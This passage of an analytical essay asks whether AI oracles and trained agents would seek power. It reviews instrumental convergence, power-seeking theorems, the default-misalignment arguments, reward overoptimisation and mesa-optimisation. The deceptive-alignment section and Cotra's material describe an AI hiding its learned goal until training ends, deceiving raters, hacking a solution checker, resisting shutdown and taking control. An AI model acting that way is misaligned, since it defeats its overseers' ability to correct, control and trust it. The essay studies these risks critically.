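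On the fit-based account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the agent wants. If the goal is to count every grain of sand, counting another grain promotes it, but owning more resources doesn't unless they are part of the goal. Sharadin therefore concludes that this account doesn't support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous either.

The fit-based half of the objection is less convincing. A person with no money who wants gum has an obvious reason to get a dollar, even though having a dollar is nothing like having gum. An account that rules out this reason would rule out most ordinary means to an end. Sharadin notes that supporters of the fit-based account usually combine it with probability, which brings back the comparison between extreme and moderate amounts.

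Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the thesis without the word "promote", for an agent that gives every outcome a value and chooses the option with the highest expected value. The agent needs no baseline, because it compares all its options. So Sharadin's demand for an account of promotion can be met or avoided. The gum example is harder to avoid, because such an agent still finds a million dollars no better than one dollar for buying gum, and worse if the million takes any effort to get.

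This leaves open-ended goals, such as calculating ever more digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin answers that even if having vast resources would help, pursuing them is difficult and may fail disastrously. The strength of this reply depends on the odds of success. Suppose an agent can safely calculate a trillion digits with its present computers, or try to seize enough computers for a thousand trillion, and a failed attempt leaves it with no digits at all. If it values every digit equally, the attempt is worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds one in a thousand. A very powerful system could reach that threshold, though a weak one might never do so. Tarsney likewise finds that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

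Sharadin also answers that nobody has shown that most superintelligent agents would have open-ended goals, and this answer holds up better. The objection therefore defeats the claim that almost any goal would make an AI dangerous, but not the claim that some goals would. To know whether a particular AI is dangerous, people would have to know something about its goals, which the thesis seemed to make unnecessary.

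### The chess engine

Omohundro's robot is dangerous partly because it can act outside the game, which an ordinary chess engine can't do. The engine lists the legal moves in a position, then the replies to each, and so on to a certain depth. It then scores the positions it reaches. A simple scoring rule counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and adds a little for mobility, the number of moves a side has available. The engine works backwards from these scores, assuming each side chooses its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

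Something like instrumental convergence occurs within a game of chess. Material and mobility help with almost any plan, whether the aim is to attack the king, win a long endgame or hold a draw. Even if its programmers scored only wins, draws and losses, an engine that searched far enough ahead would usually keep its queen. It would also sacrifice the queen to force checkmate, because the queen is useful only as a means to a better result.

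Faster hardware would help the engine win too. If each position has about 30 legal moves, looking ahead by one more move for each side takes about 900 times as much work. Yet the engine never tries to get a faster computer, because its only options are the legal moves. Its scoring rule also uses only the position on the board, so a position gets the same score no matter how many processors exist.

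More compute doesn't change this. With unlimited compute, the engine could follow every line of play to the end and work out whether each position was won, drawn or lost, but its output would still be a legal move.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, used this argument against Omohundro. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities its programmers defined, so extra computing power can't lead it to pursue that goal by other means. The group accepts that a wider set of possibilities could allow this. For example, if someone taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill combatants, it would be unsurprising if the drone killed its opponent.

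This reply works for chess engines, but Omohundro's robot had a wider set of options because he defined an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to accomplish a goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, a reference entry, makes the role of the options clearer. It starts with the policies, or courses of action, that an agent might follow, and examines whether the best policies for many different goals have something in common. If the policies are ways of playing chess, the common feature may be keeping the queen, but if they include ordering computers, it may be ordering computers. The convergent means therefore depend on which actions a system can represent and choose among.

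Some oracles, such as a weather model that can only output a probability of rain, have options nearly as narrow as the chess engine's. A language model is a harder case because it outputs words, which can be used to request a server or persuade someone to buy one. It has also learned from its training text what servers are and why people want them. But it might not treat asking for a server as an action open to it. A model that only predicts text could give "buy more servers" a high probability because an engineer would probably write it next, whether or not anyone would then buy them.

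An oracle would be as dangerous as the one in the Riemann story only if it satisfied Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which requires all four conditions from that story. Goal Realization is not enough, because it also holds for a chess engine that would benefit from more computers but never seeks them. An oracle that satisfied only Goal Pursuit could do some harm without threatening humanity, for instance by slanting its answers to get a larger computing budget. The instrumental convergence thesis can't establish the first condition, that an oracle chooses its answers for their effects in the world, because Omohundro and Bostrom both assume a system that already acts to achieve a goal.

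## Power-seeking theorems and what they imply for an oracle

Bostrom argues that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and several researchers have proved theorems to try to work out how wide that range is. Like his thesis, these theorems assume a system that acts to achieve a goal, but they can show how many goals would give such a system a reason to seek power. For an oracle, that depends mostly on whether anything that happens after it answers counts towards its goal.

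### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) set out to show that the layout of an environment can produce a tendency to seek power, even without human instincts. Some critics think people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine machines have those instincts.

The theorems use a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the chance of reaching each state next, based only on the current state and action. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate, γ, determines how much later rewards count. At 0, only the next state's reward counts, and near 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as present ones. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy earns the largest discounted total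 of rewards.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. The left corridor leads to room A, and the right corridor leads to a hall with doors to rooms B, C and D. The robot can't leave a room once it has entered, and only the room where it ends up matters. Each room has a random reward, drawn independently from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Going right is therefore best three times in four, because three of the four rooms are on that side.

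Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

power of state s = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest discounted total the agent could earn starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The factor in front converts the total to a reward per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 0.5 in room A, the average of a single draw, and 0.75 in the hall, the average of the best of three draws.

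The result doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. For example, a reward function that gives 10 for room A and 5, 2 and 0 for the other rooms makes left the best choice. These four numbers can be arranged among the rooms in 24 ways. The 10 is in room A in six of them, which makes left best, and in one of the other rooms in 18, which makes right best. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an orbit and compare the count to a vote. When they say that most reward functions favour an action, they mean that, for every starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

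"Most" has a special meaning here. A tie counts as not losing, although the theorems also give conditions that rule out a tie in every orbit. Each rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, however unlikely anyone would be to build a machine with those rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that designers usually try to choose a good reward function.

Their general theorem compares whole futures instead of rooms. Roughly, most reward functions favour going right if relabelling the states would match every possible future on the left with one on the right. A related result covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Models often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, like room A, and most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, moving into a nearby ghost ends the game, while moving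 away keeps thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few resemble the game's own scoring.

The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with γ near 1 would also accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it.

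### An oracle whose answer ends the episode

Suppose an oracle receives a question, picks one of a thousand possible answers, and the episode (one run of the task) ends. Each answer leads to its own end state. With independent random rewards, each answer has a one in a thousand chance of being best. No answer keeps more options open than another, so the bias towards power disappears. Turner and colleagues make the same point about an agent with a discount rate of 0, which looks only one step ahead, so left and right are equally likely to be best.

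Grouping the answers can still produce a lopsided vote. For example, "any answer except yes" beats "yes" by 999 to 1. But an oracle that gives one of the other 999 answers gains nothing it can use later, so the vote reflects only the grouping. Extra computing power would help the oracle find the best of the thousand answers, but it wouldn't change this, because the oracle has no later step in which to use more options.

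The bias returns if an answer affects later questions and the oracle optimises its score on those too. Suppose a brief reply leads to a follow-up question with one possible answer, while a fuller reply leads to a follow-up with three, from which the oracle can choose the best. Let each reply and follow-up answer have an independent random score between 0 and 1. If the follow-up doesn't count, the fuller reply is the better choice 50 per cent of the time. This rises to about 61 per cent if the follow-up counts half as much as the first reply, and to 67.5 per cent if they count equally.

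The same thing happens if the score depends on the state of the world after the oracle answers. A reply that persuades an engineer to give the oracle an account on a larger computer is then like the corridor to the hall, because it lets the oracle do more afterwards.

However, scoring rules for real oracles aren't chosen at random, and two sensible measures of accuracy can have opposite effects. A language model's usual penalty is never negative, so each extra question can only increase the total. An oracle that chose its replies to minimise the total over a whole session would have an incentive to end the session immediately. If it instead earned a point for every correct answer, it would have an incentive to prolong the session indefinitely. Knowing that most reward functions favour survival isn't enough to predict which incentive a particular scoring rule will create. Scoring each answer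 separately, with nothing carried over to the next, avoids both incentives.

*When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* extends the power-seeking results from reward functions to preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. It finds that most such preferences favour power in the settings where the theorems apply. An oracle with perfectly consistent preferences would still have no reason to prefer one of its thousand answers for the options it provides, because none gives it more options than the others.

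### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Real systems are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a looser requirement called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing one of its inputs, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

They illustrate this with a game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: the player meets a ghost and dies, eats a cherry, or eats an apple. Suppose death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, and the program chooses death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping the values of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Every assignment of values that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to survival. No two assignments share a counterpart,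 so those that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by at least two to one. In general, if each assignment that leads to one set of outcomes has n such unshared counterparts that lead to a second set, the assignments that lead to the second set outnumber those that lead to the first by at least n to one.

Many procedures meet this requirement, including one that picks an outcome at random and a simple learner that tries each action and then usually repeats the best, but a "stubborn" procedure that always makes the same choice does not. The random procedure needs no goal, and it tends to survive because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. Picking an outcome at random differs from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a random destination, which takes skill, rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

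Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to produce stronger power-seeking tendencies because changing the rewards can then steer an agent toward more outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game with few rewards and many traps, an early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, whatever the rewards were. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explored much better, so changing the rewards could direct it to many different collections of treasure. They argue that the agents of 2022 failed to resist shutdown only because they couldn't learn such complicated sequences of actions. On this view, more training compute could make a system more dangerous by increasing the range of outcomes it can pursue.

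This argument applies more easily to systems that carry out tasks than to oracles. Turner and Tadepalli say that retargetability is less worrying when it covers only a system's actions and not the final outcomes. Engineers can easily change which words a language model predicts by training it on different text, but they can't use recorded text to reward it for one state of the world over another. They can do that by rewarding the model for completing tasks, and a model trained both ways may be retargetable in both its actions and the outcomes it brings about.

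### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis on terms that seem favourable to Bostrom. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. The value the agent places on a possible course of history has the same expected value for every history, is as likely to fall a given distance above that expected value as below it, and is independent of the values it places on the others. Gallow then looks for choices that the agent would be more likely to make than by chance alone.

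In a one-off decision, given any two acts with different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. An oracle that answers once and stops faces this kind of decision. But the agent can be more likely to choose some acts than others when it has more than two options or decides in several stages. Gallow finds three such biases.

The agent tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act that could lead to many different histories is an average over them, so good and bad possibilities partly cancel out. An act with a certain result is more likely to have an extreme value, and the agent chooses the act with the highest value. The effect is modest. In Gallow's illustration, the agent has a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of choosing each of three acts. With three acts, the chance of choosing any one of them is always at least 25 per cent, and with four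 it is at least 12.5 per cent.

The agent also tends to preserve its desires, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose it will later choose between outcomes a and b, but can first change itself into an agent that would choose a. Keeping its desires lets it have whichever outcome it prefers, while changing them guarantees a. Gallow shows that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep them. If the values of the three possible results come from the same distribution, the probability is two-thirds, because two of those results are available only if it keeps its desires.

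Finally, the agent tends to make choices that lead to more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it waits nine times in ten. The robot at the junction faces the same kind of choice when there is one room on the left and nine on the right.

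But the bias towards having more choices can favour risking the agent's survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The bias favours roulette because only roulette can lead to another choice. Similarly, Gallow points out that killing everyone might leave an agent with fewer decisions to make, because other people create many of those decisions. Killing everyone could also leave more to chance, because people would resist in ways that are hard to predict.

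Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe. A bias toward an act may not make that act likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say either.

Readers of a draft that Gallow posted online objected to the way the argument handles long tasks. One imagined an agent with a million steps in which to change the world, which could use the first step to improve its technology and make every later step more effective. Even if any two complete plans were equally likely to suit the agent's desires, nearly all the best plans could begin with better technology. Similarly, the robot at the junction is as likely to prefer room A to any one of rooms B, C and D as the reverse, yet its best plan starts by going right three times in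 four. Gallow replied that there may be more plans that seek power, but that their results are also less predictable, and Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

Equal odds between whole plans don't rule out a shared first step. But for an oracle that gives only one answer, the whole plan is a single step, so Gallow's result applies directly.

Another reader questioned the assumption that the values of different histories are independent. An agent that loves a certain painting will probably value two histories almost equally if they differ only in where the painting hangs. This affects all of these counts, because a thousand nearly identical outcomes shouldn't have the same weight as a thousand very different ones.

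### When power can't rank the options

The theorems from reinforcement learning assume that an agent adds up rewards over time. Tarsney avoids this assumption by using a decision tree, in which a series of choices and chance events leads to a final outcome. An agent's power at any point is the range of probabilities it can give to the different outcomes. Tarsney then asks which position an agent would choose if its values were random.

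In the easy cases, one position lets the agent do everything that another does and more, so a random agent is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Extra money or computing power might extend its range this way if it made the agent better at achieving any goal, although Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. Survival also usually counts as more power, provided the agent could get the results of its own death by doing nothing.

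Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent can take one of two positions, called the shield and the lever. With the shield, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With the lever, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the other three.

| What the agent values | Chance of a good outcome with the shield | Chance with the lever |
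|---|---|---|
| It is happy with any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| It wants one particular outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily satisfied agent chooses the shield and the demanding one chooses the lever. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown values will choose. This limits what we can say about an oracle that has several ways to influence what happens next. One might get it more computers, and another might reduce the chance that its operators replace it. We would need to know what the oracle values to predict which it would choose.

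The problem largely goes away if the agent could gain near-absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would benefit both the easily satisfied agent and the demanding one. Most agents would be inclined to seek it unless they already expected to do well without it or the attempt would require too much sacrifice. The thesis would be much less predictive in a world of many strong competitors, where nobody could get close to absolute power.

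Power in Tarsney's sense doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Similarly, an oracle would have a lot of power if its users always followed its advice, even if it had never tried to gain any. Its power would threaten them only if it wanted something they didn't, and by then they might already have given it much of the power that a power-seeking agent would try to take.

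### From open options to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts the proofs but denies that they establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems of Turner and colleagues are mostly about avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would make a hostile system harder to stop, but it doesn't show that the system would be hostile. As the theorems define power, an agent that wants to save the whales has more of it when it is better able to save them.

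This objection defeats any attempt to derive catastrophe from the theorems alone. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. An argument for danger also needs claims about the agent's goals and whether people would obstruct them.

Thorstad also argues that, if the counting argument worked, it would suggest an easy fix. Engineers could replace the single state that represents shutdown with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent could count sheep, for example, but never leave. At the robot's junction, room A would become five rooms, each for counting a different number of sheep. Five of the eight rooms would then be on the left, so the robot would go left five times in eight.

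The obvious reply is that any sensible agent would see that the five rooms are much the same. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but thinks it undermines the original argument. If the rooms have nearly equal rewards, they count as little more than one, and the outcome of the vote depends on which differences the agent cares about, which we can't learn by counting states.

Turner and Tadepalli offer a partial answer in their work on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In one version of the model, rewards depend on the items the player has collected, such as keys and swords, rather than on each screen. A rearrangement swaps the values of the items, so adding more screens that show the same items makes no difference. But the result is weaker, guaranteeing only that, for a learner that can explore three rooms beyond the first, at least as many arrangements favour leaving the first room as staying there.

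Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting every arrangement of values equally could be misleading about any particular agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one, because his upbringing and his ability to learn about morality made some values much more likely than others. Training might likewise make some values far more likely in an AI.

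The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the system, but a forecast has to take their choices into account. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls this problem designer neutrality. It is serious for an oracle because rearranging the rewards for a language model's predictions would mostly produce models that earn high scores for wrong words, and nobody would train one of those. Uncertainty about the trained system's goals is more relevant, but the theorems don't model how training produces goals.

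Thorstad's 2024 paper also raises what he calls the wise fool problem. The theorems are supposed to apply to an agent clever enough to defeat humanity, but their model of its mind leaves out much of what people use to think about reasons. Thorstad also says nobody should assume a superintelligence would fail to understand why disempowering people is wrong. It might understand this without caring, but he thinks anyone who expects that has to argue for it.

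### Optimal policies and unlimited compute

Another objection is that theorems about optimal policies may be of little help in predicting how systems that people can train will behave. An optimal policy for a world as complicated as ours would need unlimited computing power, and would resemble a complete list of the best response to every situation more than a skill. Similarly, the arrangement of human neurons that would produce the most descendants might include vast knowledge at birth, but describing it wouldn't help predict how people behave. Some training methods have been proven to reach an optimal policy eventually, but the proofs generally apply to programs that store a separate value for every state, not to large neural networks.

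Someone worried about the large-compute limit can reply that the question about oracles assumes unlimited computing power. If enough compute would bring a system close to optimal, theorems about optimal policies become more relevant as compute grows. Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that the tendencies would appear after a finite amount of computation. Their example is value iteration, which repeatedly improves its estimate of how good each state is until it finds an optimal policy. If the conjecture holds, enough iterations would produce policies that tend to seek power well before the method finished, whatever estimates it started with.

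A simpler reply is that a system doesn't need to be optimal to predict that it can do very little once someone switches it off. A mediocre chess player can't calculate the best move in most positions, but still knows not to give the queen away for nothing. If survival or resources would help an agent achieve its goal, the agent may need only moderate intelligence to work that out.

These replies work well for an agent with a long-term goal, but they don't show that an oracle would become such an agent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained policies will tend to seek power only to the extent that they optimise the reward function they were trained on. Turner and Tadepalli warn that training with a reward doesn't guarantee the system will pursue that reward in new situations.

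Even a system that pursued its score perfectly might have no use for power. If it predicts recorded text, unlimited compute would make its predictions more accurate, but no prediction would put it in a better position to make the next one. Anyone using the theorems to argue that an oracle is dangerous would have to show that its score depends on what happens after it answers, or that training would give it a goal that does.

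## The argument that training for general intelligence is dangerous by default

The power-seeking theorems apply to a system that already has a goal. The default-badness argument is meant to explain where a dangerous goal would come from. According to this argument, training a generally intelligent system on almost any objective ends badly unless something specific prevents it. If that is right, an oracle's developers could choose a harmless objective, train on it successfully and still end up with a system that seeks power.

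One of the fullest versions comes from Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training Powerful AI*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the Singularity Institute. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, tells a similar story about an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Allowing for some differences between them, the argument has five premises:

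1. Enough computing power, spent on a broad and difficult objective, produces a system that can solve problems of almost any kind.
2. A system that can do this steers towards outcomes.
3. The loss function does not determine which outcomes.
4. For most of the outcomes it might steer towards, gaining power would help.
5. The system will be able to gain that power.

If each of the five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 33 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is 77 per cent. Barnett and Gillen are fairly confident of most of their individual claims but warn that a mistake could dramatically change their conclusions.

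The words "by default" add further conditions to the argument. Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, if training on human feedback and other measures of success keeps working as models grow, and if companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She makes the assumptions about racing and precautions to simplify the problem, not because she believes them.

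Neither version is about an oracle. Barnett and Gillen limit their argument to AI that could do research on the scale of curing cancer, and they accept that an AI that writes fairly simple code can be both useful and safe. Cotra sets aside the case of a company that only trains a model to imitate people. Anyone who applies the argument to a predictor therefore has to check that each premise still holds.

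### From computing power to steering

Cotra argues that training a model to predict many kinds of text very accurately pushes it to learn general things, such as how cause and effect work and how people think. A model could predict newspaper wedding announcements by memorising old ones, and it could predict many kinds of text fairly well from crude statistics, but neither method would make it very accurate across many kinds of text. Cotra then assumes that reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, could turn such a model into one that advances science by itself.

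That assumption was bold in 2022 but looks much safer now. Barnett and Gillen list the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a large scientific project, and the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis belongs on the same list, although a mathematician guided the work.

Barnett and Gillen support the premise about steering by considering what makes a project hard. A cook who has an order for a cake but no recipe has to work out the steps. Similarly, nobody can write the recipe for curing cancer. People can only describe success, for instance as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. Unexpected obstacles will come up, and there are too many possible ones for a system to store a response to each. It is more efficient to store the desired outcome and work out a response when an obstacle appears.

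This trade-off has a simple mathematical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Suppose a system will face N kinds of situation, each of which calls for different behaviour. Training has a total of P units of effort to spend, where one unit is enough to halve the number of options. It can spend them on tuning the system's habits, which spreads the effort over all N situations. Or it can build a search process into the system, which costs f(x) units and then supplies x units in whatever situation arises:

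effort applied to each situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose one unit of search takes 50 units to build. With 10 kinds of situation, putting those 50 units into habits instead gives each situation 5 units, which beats the single unit from search. With 1,000 kinds, each situation gets only 0.05 units from habits, while search still supplies 1. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The model also suggests that training has no need to produce a system that searches when simple rules are enough, as they are for playing noughts and crosses perfectly.

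A system can search without steering the world towards any outcome, as a chess engine does. Barnett and Gillen's argument requires a system that does steer the world, and they base this on the work it would do. A system that runs a research programme for years has to deal with suppliers, broken equipment and colleagues, so it steers towards outcomes outside the computer. They accept that constraints could limit how it pursues those outcomes, but they expect simple constraints to fail under pressure. For example, a ban on false statements leaves a system free to mislead people by choosing which truths to tell them.

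That example applies to oracles, but the general argument fits them less well. An oracle can answer even a difficult question about tomorrow's weather without having to overcome any obstacles in the world.

### A score that is slightly wrong

A harmless objective can fail because the score differs slightly from what people want. Goodhart's law, from economics, is that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an AI agent that earned points at checkpoints learned to circle forever collecting points instead of finishing the race.

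The same thing can happen to an oracle that has no goal. Suppose an oracle writes several candidate answers and shows the user the one a scoring program rates highest. The true quality of an ordinary answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the program scores it correctly. But one answer in a thousand contains a persuasive falsehood. The program gives such an answer a 12, although its true quality is −5.

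| Candidate answers | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 12.0 | −5.0 |

The oracle gets much better with a little extra inference compute but becomes terrible with a lot, even though its score improves steadily throughout.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a similar rise and fall in language models, which they reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often use a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, to score a language model's answers. To have a true score for comparison, Gao, Schulman and Hilton let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones on its ratings. As they selected answers more heavily for a smaller model's approval, that model's scores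 kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the result roughly followed a curve shaped like an upside-down U:

true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the language model's original behaviour, and a and b are constants. If a is 2 and b is 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 4 and returns to its starting value at d = 8. The experiment produced worse answers rather than power-seeking, but it showed that the effect occurs in systems much like the ones people use.

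How much harm optimisation can do depends on how often the score is extremely wrong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on recent theorems about the gap between a score and the true goal. If extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the gap, heavier optimisation keeps helping. As extreme gaps become more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the true result gets worse without limit. The table shows a mild version of the harmful case, because the falsehood's score is 17 points too high while no honest answer is worth more than 10.

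Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI, for instance by stopping training early or using a smaller model. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down everything people want. They also consider the harmful case a plausible default, because the score leaves so many things unconstrained. This part of the argument is weaker, because the theorems cover particular families of probability distributions, and not knowing which case applies is no evidence that the worst one does. Developers also don't always need a formula for the true goal. They can compare a weather oracle's forecasts with the weather and stop training when the forecasts get worse.

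The usual loss measures exactly how well a model predicts the recorded text it is scored on, but it is an imperfect measure of other things people want, such as the truth. Even a model with the best possible score on its training data may do worse on new data. Maier and colleagues attribute a model's remaining errors to too small a model, too little training, and too little data. Unlimited computing power could remove the first two kinds of error, but not the third.

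### A learned goal that differs from the score

Even if the score captures exactly what people want, training could still produce a system with a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what something is for from what it pursues. A bottle cap is for keeping water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. They call a system an optimiser if it searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that reduce the loss. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, they call the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

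The network's objective is then the goal it learned, which engineers didn't write. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who care about food, company and comfort, and who sometimes decide not to have children. They don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

In their maze example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and either goal earns a perfect score. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Cotra describes a real experiment of this kind in the *Appendices* to her essay. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a gem that was always yellow, and it later went for yellow objects instead of gems of other colours.

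More varied training would probably have fixed that mistake, because gems of many colours would rule out yellow as the goal. But Cotra expects variety to have a downside, because it can also make the system a better planner. If situations differ enough, an agent can't memorise a rule for each one, so it may do better by working out each time what would earn the most reward.

Correcting bad behaviour can also leave the wrong goal in place. Barnett and Gillen imagine an AI that solves puzzles and could cheat by hacking the program that checks its solutions. Engineers penalise it whenever it cheats, and it stops. It may have learned not to cheat, or it may have come to believe, falsely, that cheating doesn't work. Both would produce the same behaviour in training, but an AI with the false belief would start cheating again if it later discovered the mistake.

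Training can similarly turn a means into a goal. An AI that runs a factory might gain influence over the employees because this helps it manage the factory. Barnett and Gillen suggest that if training rewards the influence along with the good management, the AI may come to value power over people slightly for its own sake. This might not matter until the AI had a chance to gain much more power.

### Deceptive alignment

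The systems in these examples reveal their goals as soon as circumstances change. A system that understood its situation might hide its goal deliberately, which is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. It would happen in several steps:

1. Training produces a system with a goal that differs from the one the score rewards.
2. The system works out that it is in training and what earns a good score.
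3. It also works out that a poor score would lead training to change its goal.
4. It performs well so that its goal survives, because it expects to pursue that goal later.
5. Good performance leaves training with little reason to change the goal.
6. When the system no longer expects anyone to change it, it starts to pursue the goal openly.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the incentive with an agent on a small grid. Its designers reward it for reaching corner A, but its learned goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training covers only the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal to reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it pretends to share its designers' goal by going to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the other three. If training covered four of the five runs, pretending would not help, because the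 agent would reach B once either way.

Deceptive alignment also requires a system that cares about what happens after training changes it, knows roughly what training selects for, and expects the threat of change to end. A system whose goal covers only the current run has no reason to protect that goal from training. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage longer-lasting goals. They think it is most likely in tasks where the system's actions in one run affect later runs.

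Cotra's model, Alex, could deceive people even without a hidden goal, because human raters sometimes reward false answers. A model that understood its raters could earn the highest reward by deceiving them whenever they wouldn't notice and being honest otherwise. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Better raters would reduce the problem but not remove it. In the *Appendices*, she writes that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s using ratings from its best scholars, complete honesty still wouldn't have earned the highest score.

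This version more closely resembles an oracle that learns from people's ratings. In the lab, such training may produce little worse than flattery and a few convincing errors. In Cotra's story, the danger grows once Magma puts many copies of Alex to work in the world, where they could get more reward by taking control of it than by pleasing people. If Magma punished a failed attempt, Alex might learn only to wait for a better chance.

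### The counting argument

The counting argument tries to show that deceptive alignment is likely, not just possible. An honest system has to have the goal its designers intended, or something very close to it, while a deceptive system could have almost any long-term goal, since every such goal gives it a reason to perform well in training. Far more goals therefore lead a system to perform well deceptively than honestly, so training will probably produce a deceptive system. In an early form of this argument, Hubinger and colleagues write that most goals that fit the training data are wrong, and that deception is likely to preserve one of these.

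Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks don't work. Of the parameter settings that fit a large network's training data, the vast majority fail on new data. If training picked among them at random, networks would almost never handle new data well. They often do, so training must strongly favour some settings over others.

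The chance of deception depends on how likely training is to reach each goal, as well as on how many goals are deceptive. Suppose there is one honest goal and a thousand deceptive ones. If training is equally likely to reach each of them, the chance of deception is 99.9 per cent. If training is 10,000 times more likely to reach the honest goal than any particular deceptive one, the chance is about 9 per cent for the same set of goals.

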